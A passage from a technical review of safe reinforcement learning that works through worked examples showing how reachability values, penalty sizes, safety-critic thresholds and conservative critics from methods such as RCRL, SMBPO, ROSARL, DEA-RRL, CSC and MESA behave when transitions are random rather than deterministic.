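RCRL maximises reward from states where $V_h^* \le 0$, subject to the constraint that the policy's own value there is also at or below zero. From all other states a violation is unavoidable, and the agent only tries to minimise the worst violation. RCRL enforces the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, a learned weight on the constraint that varies by state. The weight for a state rises while the policy's value there is positive and falls while it is negative. Ganai and colleagues, whose RESPO method builds on RCRL, object to how it handles states where a violation is unavoidable, even without noise. Once the worst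 violation can no longer be reduced, the agent has no reason to avoid smaller ones, so it may keep violating the constraint indefinitely when it could have returned to safety.

Now suppose the next state is random. The agent is at a state with margin −1, and its action leads to a lasting violation with margin +1 with probability 0.1, and otherwise to a state where the margin stays at −1 for ever. (This example does not come from Yu and colleagues.) Over many trips, temporal-difference updates settle at the average:

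$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-1) = -0.8.$$

This value is negative, so the state counts as safe even though the true probability of violation is 0.1. Taking the maximum avoids averaging over time, but learning from random transitions still averages over outcomes, so the nine safe outcomes in ten outweigh the one violation.

In general, suppose a bad outcome has margin $m$ and a good one has margin $-n$. An action with violation probability $p$ passes as long as $pm - (1-p)n \le 0$, which means

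$$p \le \frac{n}{n+m}.$$

With margins of +1 and −1, the agent accepts a risk of up to 0.5. If good outcomes leave a clearance of 9 instead of 1, it accepts a risk of up to 0.9. The size of the negative margins, which made no difference under deterministic transitions, now determines how much risk the agent takes. A car on an open road could therefore accept a higher chance of collision than one in a narrow street.

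In their survey, Ganai, Gao and Herbert describe the learned value in a stochastic setting as the expected maximum cost along a run, and call it neither useful nor well defined for hard constraints. The recursion can underestimate even this expected maximum, which is an error in the unsafe direction. It averages over the future before taking the maximum with the current margin, and the maximum of an average is never more than the average of the maxima.

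Setting every negative margin to zero prevents good outcomes from cancelling bad ones. RESPO (Ganai et al.) defines its cost this way, so the cost measures only the size of a violation. The average in the example is then 0.1, and it can be zero only if the violation probability is zero. Risky states therefore no longer pass, but even a very small risk makes a state fail. The average is also ambiguous, since 0.1 could mean a one-in-ten chance of a violation of size 1 or a certain violation of size 0.1. If RCRL used such a margin, the multiplier would rise to its upper limit at every state with some risk, and the agent would give up reward almost everywhere to reduce violations. Replacing the margin with a 0–1 indicator removes the ambiguity and gives the recursion for violation probability.

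Discounting causes a further problem, and this one does not need noise. The plain backup is not a contraction, so most learning methods use a version due to Fisac and colleagues (2019):

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\{h(s),\, V(s')\}.$$

*λ-Reachability* (2026), which applies this equation to humanoid robots, notes that the solution approaches the undiscounted value as $\gamma$ approaches 1. When $\gamma$ is below 1, the solution can have the wrong sign. Suppose a violation is certain to begin in $k$ steps and never end, and the margin is −1 before it begins and +1 from then on. The equation then gives $V = 2\gamma^k - 1$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ this is negative from $k = 69$ onwards, so a state that is certain to lead to a crash in 69 steps counts as safe.

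With noise, the same equation can approve a policy that is bound to fail. If the violation has probability 0.01 at every step and the margin is otherwise −1, the agent is certain to violate the constraint sooner or later. The undiscounted value is 1, which correctly marks the policy as unsafe. The discounted value solves

$$V = -0.01 + 0.99\,(0.01 + 0.99V),$$

which gives −0.005, and the policy passes.

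An alternative discount, $V(s) = \max\{h(s), \gamma V(s')\}$, keeps the sign correct under deterministic transitions because it multiplies each future margin by a positive number and then takes the largest. The survey by Ganai, Gao and Herbert reports that it converges more slowly and that most researchers use the 2019 version. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticises some recent discounted formulations for changing the original meaning of reachability, and proposes a backup that preserves it. This backup solves the problem of the distant crash, but not that of averaging over random outcomes.

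The deterministic assumption is still common in new work. *CrossSafe* (2026), which concerns safety filters for different robot bodies, writes the next state as a fixed function of the current state and action, as does *λ-Reachability*. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, do allow random transitions. Their margin $g$ has the opposite sign, so a state is safe if $g \ge 0$, and their safety backup is

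$$Q(s,a,d) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{g(s),\; \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[Q(s',a',d')\big]\Big\}.$$

An imaginary opponent chooses the disturbance $d$, such as a push, that does the most harm. The next state can still be random after the agent and the opponent have chosen, so the backup averages over the possible next states.

Whether this backup detects the one-in-ten violation therefore depends on how the designer models it. If the violation is one of the opponent's options, the opponent picks it, the value is negative and the action fails the test. If it is part of the random transition, the value is about 0.8 and the action passes. Rao and colleagues report almost no violations at test time in simulated control tasks with adversarial disturbances. These results are evidence that the backup protects against the opponent, but they provide little evidence about risk that the designer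 has left in the transition probabilities.

### A penalty large enough to deter any violation

Another approach keeps ordinary reinforcement learning and changes only the reward. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculate how large a penalty must be to ensure that the best policy never violates the constraint. Unlike the penalty in the two-route example from the first section, this penalty does not depend on the probability of failure, because an unsafe action is certain to fail when transitions are deterministic.

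Their method, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), makes every violation an absorbing state, where the agent receives a reward of $-C$ at every step. Violations must also follow soon after the mistake that causes them. Thomas and colleagues' example is a car that is already too close to a pedestrian to stop: the collision comes within the time it takes to brake. Let $H^*$ be the largest number of steps between an unsafe action and the resulting violation, whatever the agent does in between. If all ordinary rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, the condition is

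$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}.$$

The proof compares the best possible result of an unsafe action with the worst possible result of a safe one. After an unsafe action, the agent can earn $r_{\max}$ for at most $H^*$ steps and then receives $-C$ for ever, so its return is at most

$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H^*}) - C\gamma^{H^*}}{1-\gamma}.$$

After a safe action, the agent can stay safe forever and earn at least $r_{\min}$ per step, for a discounted return of at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The condition on $C$ keeps the return after an unsafe action below this amount, so an optimal policy never takes an unsafe action when a safe one is available.

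With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H^* = 10$, a value of $C = 0.11$ is enough. An unsafe action can earn at most 9.56 before the violation and then loses 9.95, both discounted, while the worst safe action earns 0. The penalty can be this small because it recurs for ever and follows every unsafe action with certainty. (Thomas and colleagues' formal definition counts $H^*$ from the dead-end, one step later than their proof does. On that count the exponent should be $H^*+1$, and the threshold in this example rises from 0.106 to 0.117.)

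The agent doesn't know the transitions and has to learn a model of them. For the theory, Thomas and colleagues use a model that predicts a set of possible next states, $\hat{T}(s,a)$, and call it calibrated if the set always contains the true one. Their "Bellmin" backup then assumes the worst state in the set:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{s' \in \hat{T}(s,a)} \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

This backup is a contraction, and with a calibrated model its solution is never higher than the true value. If some action in a state has a Bellmin value of at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, that action is safe, and so is the action with the highest Bellmin value. The guarantee applies only where such an action exists. Far from the training data, the set of possible next states has to be large to contain the true one, so the worst state in the set may make every action look unsafe.

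In the practical algorithm, several neural networks predict the next state, and the agent trains on imagined runs of ten steps. Thomas and colleagues fit the value function to the networks' average prediction instead of the worst one, because using the worst seemed too conservative and hindered exploration. The theorem does not cover this version. Thomas and colleagues tested it on four simulated robots. Three had to avoid falling over, and the fourth, a running "cheetah", had to keep its head off the ground. Averaged over five runs per task, SMBPO earned rewards similar to or higher than those of several model-free methods, with a fraction of their violations. A larger $C$ further reduced violations but slowed learning.

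SMBPO may do better partly because it looks further ahead. Thomas and colleagues tried only three risk discounts for the model-free methods, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. For Recovery RL they chose 0.5 or 0.6, with thresholds between 0.2 and 0.4, depending on the task. With these settings, a fall that is certain to happen raises the critic's value above the threshold only when it is one to three steps away, while SMBPO's imagined runs cover ten steps.

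Under stochastic transitions the penalty has to outweigh a reward that the agent usually gets to keep. Suppose one action earns 1 at every step for ever, unless it leads to a violation at the next step, which happens with probability $p$. The alternative is completely safe and earns 0 for ever. Thomas and colleagues do not work through such a case, but the calculation is short. The risky action has the value

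$$1 + \gamma\,\frac{(1-p) - pC}{1-\gamma},$$

which is below zero only if

$$C > \frac{1}{\gamma p} - 1.$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $p = 0.01$, the penalty must exceed 100, and for $p = 0.001$ it must exceed about 1,000. With the penalty $C = 0.11$ from the deterministic condition, the agent would take the risky action unless that action's probability of failure were above 0.91.

No finite penalty $C$ deters the action for every $p$, because the penalty needed grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. In a system with finitely many states and actions, some finite penalty deters every avoidable risk, but the designer would need to know the probabilities to calculate it. Even if the designer accepts a small risk, the level that a given penalty allows depends on the reward. A penalty of 19.2 makes the agent refuse the action when $p$ exceeds 0.05, but if the action earned only 0.5 per step,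 the agent would refuse it when $p$ exceeds 0.026.

In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to stochastic transitions. They define the risk of an action as its violation probability when the agent follows the safest policy afterwards, and call an action $p$-safe if this risk is below $p$ and $p$-irrecoverable otherwise. They then assume that every $p$-irrecoverable action leads to a violation within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$, whatever the agent does next. The same comparison of returns as before gives a condition whose main part is

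$$C > \frac{r_{\max}(1-q\gamma^H) - (1-p)\,r_{\min}}{q\gamma^H - p}.$$

With $p = 0$ and $q = 1$, this reduces to the deterministic condition. However, the last step of the derivation divides by $q\gamma^H - p$, which is valid only if that quantity is positive. According to the appendix, $q$ cannot exceed $p$, which makes the quantity negative, so the argument does not yield a usable penalty.

The extension works if no action has an intermediate risk. Suppose every action either has a risk below 0.05 or leads to a violation within ten steps with probability at least 0.5. Then $p = 0.05$ and $q = 0.5$ satisfy the assumption, and with rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, any $C$ above 1.37 is enough. A drone that is either under control or in a spin might fit this description. A drone whose risk rises gradually with the wind would not, because some of its actions would have risks just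 above the limit. Thomas and colleagues left experiments with stochastic systems to future work, so the paper offers no empirical support for the extension.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, include randomness in the penalty from the start. They ask for the smallest penalty that makes the optimal policy minimise the probability of a violation, in tasks without a discount that always end eventually. If a violation ends the episode, their answer is a one-off reward of

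$$\min\Big\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{\kappa}\Big\}.$$

$D$ is the longest average time to finish from any state under any policy. The controllability $\kappa$ (written $C$ in the paper) measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of policies, Nangue Tasse and colleagues find the largest difference, across all states, between their probabilities of ending safely. $\kappa$ is the smallest of these values over all pairs. It is 1 in a deterministic task and approaches 0 as actions lose their influence on the outcome.

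In the two-route example, "short" ends safely with probability 0.9 and "long" with probability 1, so $\kappa = 0.1$. Rewards lie between 0 and 10 and the longer episode takes two steps, so the formula gives a penalty of $10 \times 2/0.1 = 200$. Halving the probability of falling halves $\kappa$ and doubles the penalty, so the penalty scales with $1/p$, as in the SMBPO calculation. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that any smaller penalty leaves the optimal policy unsafe. This is true of the deterministic version of their own small example but not of the two-route example, where any penalty above 40 makes the agent take the long route with the actual rewards. Even with the least favourable rewards between 0 and 10, a penalty above 190 is enough.

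Computing $D$ and $\kappa$ requires knowing the outcomes of all policies, so the practical algorithm estimates the penalty from the agent's value function. It subtracts the highest value or reward seen so far from the lowest, and sets $\kappa$ to 1, as if the environment were deterministic. Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue that the penalty still grows in a stochastic environment, because each accidental violation lowers the value estimates. But in their small example, a penalty based on $D$ alone did worst of the versions they compared.

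The penalty can also stop growing too early. In the two-route example, the highest reward is 10 and the lowest value is $-0.1w$, at the edge state E, where $w$ is the penalty. With exact value estimates, the penalty therefore settles where $w = 10 + 0.1w$, at about 11.1. The short route is then worth 8.9 and the long route 6, so the agent keeps taking the short one and falls in one run out of ten. Noisy estimates would push the penalty somewhat higher, because the algorithm keeps the lowest value estimated so far, but nothing ensures that the penalty reaches 40.

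### A threshold for dead-ends

Raising the penalty also changes how the agent pursues its task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces DEA-RRL, a method that leaves the reward alone and uses a safety critic to block actions that lead into dead-ends. When the critic's value for a proposed action reaches a threshold, a recovery policy takes over. The critic estimates risk under the recovery policy, so the threshold can be derived mathematically.

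The theorem assumes deterministic transitions and a horizon $H$ within which every dead-end leads to a violation. If the recovery policy is optimal and the critic exact, the value of each state falls into one of three ranges:

| State | Value under the optimal recovery policy |
|---|---|
| Violation | 1 |
| Dead-end | at least $\gamma^{H-1}$ |
| Any other state | 0 |

An action that enters a dead-end therefore has a value of at least $\gamma \times \gamma^{H-1} = \gamma^H$, while an action that leads to a safe state has a value of 0. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at $\gamma^H$ and allow only actions with lower values. An agent that starts in a safe state then never enters a dead-end, and the filter never blocks an action that keeps it safe. Any positive threshold below $\gamma^H$ would allow the same actions, because no action has a value between 0 and $\gamma^H$.

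With deterministic transitions, the value also indicates how many steps remain before a violation. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) defines a "constraint decay function" $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation. It satisfies the same recursion as the discounted safety critic. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a value of 0.349 means that a violation will occur in exactly ten steps. To identify the states where the policy stays safe forever, the algorithm only checks whether the value is zero. In all other states, it changes the policy to minimize the value, which delays the violation.

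Under stochastic transitions, the value becomes the average of $\gamma^N$, so 0.349 no longer has a single meaning. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it can mean a certain violation in ten steps or a 0.387 probability of violation at the next step, since $0.9 \times 0.387 \approx 0.349$. DEA-RRL's theorem sets the threshold at this value for $\gamma = 0.9$ and $H = 10$, so an action passes if its probability of violation at the next step is below 0.387 and it otherwise leads to safety. The critic cannot distinguish these possible immediate violations from the certain, later ones that the threshold was meant to detect.

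(The figure of 0.387, which is not in the paper, follows the way the proof counts steps. The paper's training target assigns the cost to the transition itself, without a discount, and the limit is then 0.349.)

The filter checks each action separately, so the agent can take such a risk repeatedly. If the filter allows five actions in a row that each have a failure probability of 0.38, the chance of at least one violation is $1 - 0.62^5$, or about 91 per cent.

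A discount closer to 1 makes the critic a better estimate of the violation probability, but it also makes the rule more permissive. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the same horizon, the threshold is 0.904, and the rule allows actions with a failure probability of up to 0.91 at the next step. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, so does the threshold. A high threshold is harmless when every value is either 0 or at least $\gamma^H$, but noise produces values in between.

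Lowering the threshold can limit immediate risk. For $\gamma = 0.9$, a threshold of 0.045 blocks every action that has a probability of 0.05 or more of causing a violation at the next step. But a violation ten steps after the action is discounted to about a third of its probability, so the threshold still allows actions that lead to one with a probability of up to 0.129. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how discounting affects a related quantity, the value of reaching a safe set of states under random transitions. For a fixed policy, the discounted and undiscounted values are positive in the same states, though the discounted value is higher when the policy reaches the set sooner. Similarly, a discounted safety critic can show whether there is any risk at all.

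Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem ignores uncertainty. They recommend a small threshold in practice because outcomes are random and data are limited. However, they use a threshold of 0.7 in one of their comparisons. For future work, they propose adapting the threshold to an estimate of uncertainty.

The experiments with DEA-RRL used five simulated navigation tasks in which any violation ended the episode. In 500 test episodes per task, agents trained with DEA-RRL violated the constraint in 1.8 to 9.1 per cent of episodes, compared with 4.3 to 90.8 per cent for agents trained on reward alone. According to the theorem, the rate would be zero with an exact critic and deterministic transitions. The remaining violations could come from errors in the critic, randomness or both, and the experiments do not separate these causes. The results still show that a threshold rule can be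 useful when its theorem doesn't strictly apply.

### Near-deterministic systems and bounded noise

A safety rule that assumes deterministic transitions can still limit the probability of a violation if the machine is almost deterministic, as many are. A factory robot arm, for example, does nearly the same thing each time it receives the same command. Suppose the outcome of each step differs from the predicted one with probability at most one in a million. By Boole's inequality, the probability of any deviation in a thousand steps is at most 0.001. If the rule prevents violations on every run without a deviation, the probability of a violation over those steps is also at most 0.001. This bound is enough for many practical purposes, and it requires no estimate of what happens after a deviation.

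Constant small disturbances, such as wind or sensor noise, do not fit that description, because almost every step deviates a little. If the disturbance has a known limit, the designer can assume the worst at every step. The backup for the margin then takes the worst possible next state instead of an average:

$$V(s) = \max\Big\{h(s),\; \min_a \max_{s' \text{ possible}} V(s')\Big\}.$$

In the example with a one-in-ten violation, this gives +1 instead of −0.8, and the state correctly fails the test. Thomas and colleagues' Bellmin backup can provide the same protection if its set contains every next state with positive probability, not just the one true next state of the deterministic theory. The proof still works if a dead-end is defined as any state from which the worst outcomes can force a violation within $H^*$ steps.

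Ganai, Gao and Herbert conclude in their survey that reachability values, especially learned ones, are rigorously defined only for deterministic dynamics or for disturbances with known limits. Methods for the deterministic case have scaled to larger systems. Of the seven model-free methods in the survey's overview, five assume no noise, and one of those five has handled 112 state variables. The methods that plan for adversarial disturbances all rely on a model of the system, and none has handled more than ten variables. One of them trains an opponent to choose the disturbances, which avoids an exhaustive search for the worst case, but a poorly trained opponent may miss the most harmful disturbance and make an unsafe state appear safe.

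This approach can also handle unbounded noise if the designer ignores extreme values. A Gaussian disturbance falls more than four standard deviations from its mean about once in 16,000 steps. If the designer plans for the worst case within that range, Boole's inequality limits the probability of a violation over 100 steps to about 0.6 per cent. This limit is valid even though the rule treats every disturbance inside the range as if it were certain.

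This works because extreme gusts are rare and the agent can withstand ordinary ones while giving up little reward. At edge E in the two-route example, the harmful outcome is one of only two possible outcomes and has a probability of 0.1, so it is not an extreme value of some disturbance. If the designer leaves it out, the rule allows the short route, where the harmful outcome occurs one time in ten. Including it forces the agent to take the long route and earn 6 instead of 10, even when the limit on the probability of violation is 0.2, which would allow the short route every time.

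## Learning the critic from data

At the edge state E, an agent can apply a risk limit of 0.2 only if it knows that the probability of falling is 0.1. It has to learn such probabilities from experience, in all but the smallest problems by training a neural network as a safety critic. Most methods share a basic procedure but differ in which policy's behaviour the critic predicts and in how they handle a shortage of violations to learn from.

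### From stored transitions to an estimate

After each step the agent stores a record $(s, a, s', c)$, where $c$ is 1 if $s$ is a violation and 0 otherwise. At each update, the algorithm draws a random batch of old records and computes a target for each:

$$y = c + (1-c)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,Q_{\text{target}}(s',a').$$

This is the discounted Bellman backup with a single sampled next state. The algorithm then adjusts the critic's weights so that $Q(s,a)$ moves towards $y$. $Q_{\text{target}}$ is the target network, a copy of the critic that changes more slowly. Without the copy, every update would also shift the targets for the next one, which can make training unstable.

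Each record contains only the environment's response to an action, so it doesn't matter which policy chose that action. Since the record doesn't include the next action $a'$, the algorithm samples it from the policy being evaluated, and can therefore reuse transitions that a much older policy collected.

Recovery RL (Thananjeyan et al.) minimises the squared error $\tfrac12(Q-y)^2$. The choice of loss matters under stochastic transitions because the same state and action can produce different targets. Without a discount, nine in ten targets at E are 0 and the rest are 1. Average squared error is lowest when the prediction is their mean, 0.1, and the same is true of cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Average absolute error is lowest at their median, 0, so a critic trained with it would treat E as safe. If E always led to the same state, all three losses would lead to the same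 prediction.

A classifier can also learn from complete runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) labels each state of a simulated four-legged robot by whether the run fails within a fixed number of steps. These labels do not depend on the critic's own estimates, but they describe the policy that produced the run, so they go out of date as the policy changes.

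A new critic also needs some violations to learn from. Thananjeyan and colleagues give it a set of offline examples. A person can collect these under supervision, and they need not show the robot succeeding at its task. The algorithm trains the critic and the recovery policy on these examples first, then updates both after every step the agent takes. Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) build on Recovery RL in *MESA*. For a navigation task, they collected similar data by letting a random policy keep running after each collision, which gave them 10,000 transitions containing 680 violations.

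Visiting risky states more often to collect violations does not bias the critic, as long as the data include everything that happens there. Selecting records by their outcome does bias it. If a designer kept every fall from E but only one in nine of the safe trips, half of the records would show a fall and the critic would learn a probability of 0.5. In a deterministic system, selecting by outcome would do no harm because each action has only one outcome.

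### Whose future the critic predicts

The policy that supplies $a'$ determines which probability the critic learns. Suppose a car arrives at a bend, B, where braking leads to a violation with probability 0.02 and keeping its speed does so with probability 0.6. An unskilled task policy brakes only one time in four. A filter with a limit of 0.1 would block the faster action and let a recovery policy choose instead. The risk of arriving at B then depends on who drives from there:

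| Behaviour at B | Violation probability |
|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 0.455 |
| Task policy with filter, recovery policy brakes half the time | 0.24 |
| Task policy with filter, recovery policy always brakes | 0.02 |
| Safest possible policy | 0.02 |

A critic for the task policy estimates the risk at B as 0.455, so a limit of 0.1 keeps the car away from the bend, although it could easily recover there. This avoidance can persist because a car that never reaches the bend can't learn to brake there.

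A safest-policy critic lets the car approach. Its correct value is the minimum over all policies, so it never exceeds the value for any particular policy, and the same limit allows at least as many actions. But the risk of approaching is 0.02 only if something makes the car brake at B. If the unskilled policy stays in control, the risk is still 0.455. A safest-policy critic therefore suits a system that can take over from the task policy, but it doesn't estimate how safe the task policy is on its own.

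Thananjeyan and colleagues evaluate the executed mixture of task and recovery policies, since the task policy never acts unfiltered. The estimate reflects the system's actual risk, but it depends on the filter's limit. Raising the limit above 0.6 would stop the filter from intervening at B, and the risk there would rise from 0.02 to 0.455 even with a perfect recovery policy. Zhang and colleagues' DEA-RRL instead evaluates the recovery policy, which approximates the safest policy only to the extent that its training has succeeded.

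### Where the estimates go wrong

The safer the agent, the fewer violations it has to learn from. If the violation probability per episode is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent episodes without a violation is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest probability that $n$ clean episodes leave plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Supporting a claim of at most one violation in 1,000 episodes therefore takes about 3,000 episodes without a violation. A single violation among them would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 1,000. The policy has to stay the same throughout, so violation-free training episodes don't support the claim for the final policy, because the policy keeps changing during training. If the transitions and the policy were deterministic and the starting state were fixed, one episode would be enough.

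A critic can pool experience from similar states, so it may produce a good estimate from fewer episodes, but there is no way to confirm from the data that the estimate is good. Training is also slow when violations are rare. With one violation per 1,000 episodes of 500 steps, only one stored transition in 500,000 has $c = 1$, and a random batch of 256 contains one about once in 2,000 updates.

Bootstrapping, the use of the critic's own estimates as targets, spreads errors from one state to the states that lead to it. If every backup adds a bias of $b$, the total can reach $b/(1-\gamma_{\text{risk}})$. A bias of 0.001 can grow to 0.1 with a discount of 0.99, but only to 0.005 with a discount of 0.8. The low discounts in Recovery RL, which make its critic short-sighted, also limit this accumulation.

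*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), which trains policies from stored data alone, points out that critic errors matter more for costs than for rewards. A reward critic can lead to the right choice even if all its values are wrong, as long as it ranks the actions correctly. A cost critic's values must also be accurate, because the algorithm compares them with a fixed limit.

The critic also tends to underestimate risk when the agent chooses actions for their low estimated risk. Suppose two actions each have a true risk of 0.1, and the critic's estimate for each is independently 0.05 or 0.15 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the lower of the two averages 0.075. A safest-policy critic takes this minimum in every backup, and training a policy to reduce estimated risk has a similar effect.

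Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, measured the bias of the critics in two established methods that limit expected cumulative cost. They compared the critics' estimates with average costs over 1,000 episodes under the same policy, and found that the critics consistently and substantially underestimated the true cost during training. Their remedy stores recent unsafe states and adds a cost to states that resemble them. A correction reduces this added cost when the estimates exceed the measured costs. In their experiments, the remaining bias was close to zero. Adding a constant to the cost worked less well, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. The measurements concern cumulative cost, but a critic for violation probability has the same source of bias.

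Changes to the policy cause further error. The critic needs time to adjust to each new version, and until then its estimates describe an earlier one. The new policy may also choose actions that rarely appear in the stored data. The critic extrapolates the risk of those actions from others, and if its estimate is too low, a filter lets the agent try them.

### Conservative Safety Critics

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, tackled the problem of untried actions by training the critic to overestimate the probability of failure. Their method, CSC, adapts a technique for learning from stored data that deliberately underestimates rewards, and reverses its sign. The critic minimises

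$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big],$$

where $D$ is the stored data and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. The last term is the usual squared error. The bracket lowers the estimates for actions in the data and raises them for actions that the current policy would choose.

The size of the adjustment is easy to calculate if the critic is a table with a separate entry for each state and action. Let $\beta(a \mid s)$ be the share of action $a$ among the stored actions in state $s$, and $\bar y$ the average target. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

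$$Q(s,a) = \bar y(s,a) + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)} - 1\right).$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the estimate for an action that makes up 20 per cent of the data but 60 per cent of the policy's choices rises by 0.1. If the only other action makes up 80 per cent of the data and 40 per cent of the choices, its estimate falls by 0.025. The average adjustment over the policy's choices is +0.05. This average is never negative, but the estimate for an individual action can be too low.

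The adjustment depends on the ratio between how often the policy chooses an action and how often that action occurs in the data. If the two frequencies are equal, the adjustment is zero, whether the agent has tried the action ten times or ten thousand. CSC therefore guards against unfamiliar actions, but not against rare violations that can follow a familiar action and have not yet occurred.

Overestimating risk makes sense because an overestimate only loses the agent some reward, while an underestimate can lead the agent to try an action and fail before the critic corrects its estimate. However, a blocked action produces no new data, so an overestimate can last.

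CSC uses the critic in two places. When it updates the policy, it limits the estimated failure probability to $\chi$ and also limits how far the new policy can move from the old one. When the agent acts, it samples an action from its policy and executes it only if the critic's value is at most

$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)\big(\chi - \hat V_C\big),$$

where $\hat V_C$ is the failure rate measured in the previous round of training. Otherwise it samples again. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a limit of 0.03 and a measured rate of 0.01, the threshold is only 0.0002. If the measured rate is above 0.03, the threshold is negative and no estimate between 0 and 1 can pass. After 100 samples without success, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

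The main theorem bounds the failure probability of each new policy. With probability at least $1-\omega$,

$$V_C^{\text{new}} \le \chi + \zeta + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{2\delta} - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\zeta$ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate and shrinks with more data. An action's advantage is how much riskier it is than the policy's average choice in that state, and $\Delta$ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates this advantage. The square-root term accounts for the change of policy. $\delta$ is the upper limit on the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the old and new policies, and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average advantage of the new policy's actions.

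For the bound to fall to $\chi$, the overestimate $\Delta$ has to outweigh the other two error terms. Bharadhwaj and colleagues use the worst case, $\epsilon_C = 2$, and derive the requirement

$$\Delta > \frac{2\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma} + (1-\gamma)\zeta.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, $\Delta$ would have to exceed 28, but estimates between 0 and 1 cannot overstate an advantage by more than 2. The requirement can be met only when $\delta$ is below about 0.00005, which allows only very small policy changes. A smaller $\epsilon_C$ would help, but nobody can calculate it before the update.

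The theorem also assumes that the agent always finds an action below the threshold and that $\alpha$ exceeds a value that depends on unknown properties of the environment. Its proof applies an inequality for discounted costs to an undiscounted failure probability. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails early in training, when the critic is inaccurate and the agent stops searching after 100 samples. A second theorem, which relies on the first and therefore on the same assumptions, bounds the total number of failures. If $\chi$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$ over the training iterations $t$, the total grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, so four times as much training at most doubles the bound.

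The experiments used five simulated tasks: steering a point around traps, steering a car around traps, pushing a block without toppling it, pushing a block without leaving a marked area, and walking with a four-legged robot. The limit $\chi$ was 0.03, and each method ran with four random seeds. CSC reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier safe exploration methods, while earning similar or higher rewards. One comparison method, which used an ensemble of critics instead of the conservative loss, also reached a failure rate near zero, but much later than CSC.

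Even with $\chi$ set to zero, the agent failed quite a few times. An agent that learns about failure only from a yes-or-no signal has to fail a few times before its critic has any failures to learn from. The failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. The experiments therefore support the claim that the method reduces accidents during training, but not the theorem's claim about every update.

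### Adapting to changed dynamics

A critic trained on one machine can be wrong about another, or about the same machine after a motor has weakened. The same states count as violations, but different actions lead to them. Luo and colleagues designed MESA for this case. It uses records from several versions of a system to find initial weights from which the critic can adapt quickly to a new version.

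For each training environment $i$, the algorithm takes one trial gradient step on that environment's data and measures the critic's loss $L_i$ afterwards. It then chooses the initial weights $\psi$ to make the losses after the step small:

$$\min_\psi \sum_i L_i\big(\psi - \alpha\nabla L_i(\psi)\big).$$

Training a critic on the pooled data would instead optimize one set of weights to fit all environments as well as possible without adaptation. MESA adapts its critic to the new environment with a small data set. The agent then starts learning its task under Recovery RL's filter, which continues to update the critic.

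For navigation, Luo and colleagues used 20 to 25 training environments with 10,000 transitions each, and about 100 or 200 transitions from the new environment. For two simulated running robots, a "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant", the environments differed in which joint had lost power. Each training set had about 400,000 transitions, and the new environment's set had 40,000.

MESA cut violations by up to half on the running robots, with similar task performance. On the navigation tasks it was only slightly better than a critic trained on pooled data, perhaps because the changes in dynamics hardly affected which actions were safe. It also had no clear advantage in balancing a pole of a new length. For the cheetah, a quarter of the adaptation data was enough, but performance declined with an eighth.

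These comparisons count only the violations after adaptation. The cheetah's adaptation data contained about 2,400 violations and the ant's about 11,200, all from the new environment. These violations are no problem in a simulator, but on a physical robot they could cause most of the damage. The navigation data contained only 15 and 36 violations.

At first the critic estimates risk under the policies that collected the offline data. Those policies violated the constraint often, so the critic initially overestimates the risk of a more careful agent. Luo and colleagues consider this an advantage. The filter intervenes often early on, and less often as new experience makes the estimates reflect the risk under the task policy.

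### Calibration, noise and ignorance

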